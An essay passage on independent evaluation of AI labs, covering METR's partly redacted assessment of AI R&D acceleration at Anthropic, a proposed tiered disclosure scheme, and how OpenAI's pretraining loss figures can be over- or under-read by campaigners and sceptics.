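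Outside evaluators can see evidence that the public can't. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

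This is much better than silent redaction, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. A second evaluator with the same access could help by reaching its own conclusion before seeing METR's.

METR had earlier reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal tests of AI research ability. METR saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators working inside a company could also check whether the answers are complete.

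Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would monitor measures such as the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Their independence depends on who chooses and pays them, and on whether the company can end their access after an unwelcome finding. A regulator with legal powers could fix these terms, which a company could otherwise change.

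A layered system would give each group as much as it needs and can safely hold:

| Group | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Public | The result and its range, the main assumptions, who paid for the work, and a description of what is missing |
| Outside evaluators | The code, the test questions and enough internal data to repeat the calculation |
| Regulator | Access to everything, including the details of dangerous capabilities |

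Companies sometimes overestimate how much they need to hide. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki, who admitted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position but thought shared safety measures justified this. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suspected that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contained the same kind of figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic published such figures only a month after considering them too sensitive to release.

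### The same tests for campaigners and sceptics

People who want AI to slow down and people who think the danger is exaggerated also have conclusions that suit them, and both groups can find support in OpenAI's loss figures.

A campaigner could quote the finding that OpenAI's progress has become seven times as fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The ratio is about seven, but because the earlier rate is so small, a slight change in it would alter the ratio a lot. If the earlier rate were 0.01 higher or lower, the ratio would be about 5 or 13, with the same recent rate. The two rates are therefore more informative than the ratio. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of text from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby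 Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

On the earlier part of the same graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Citing this as evidence that AI had stalled would be misleading, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which pretraining loss does not measure. A sceptic could more fairly cite WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch found no acceleration. It gives AI systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so it may show how they do on work that companies have not specifically trained them for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in the trend reliably.
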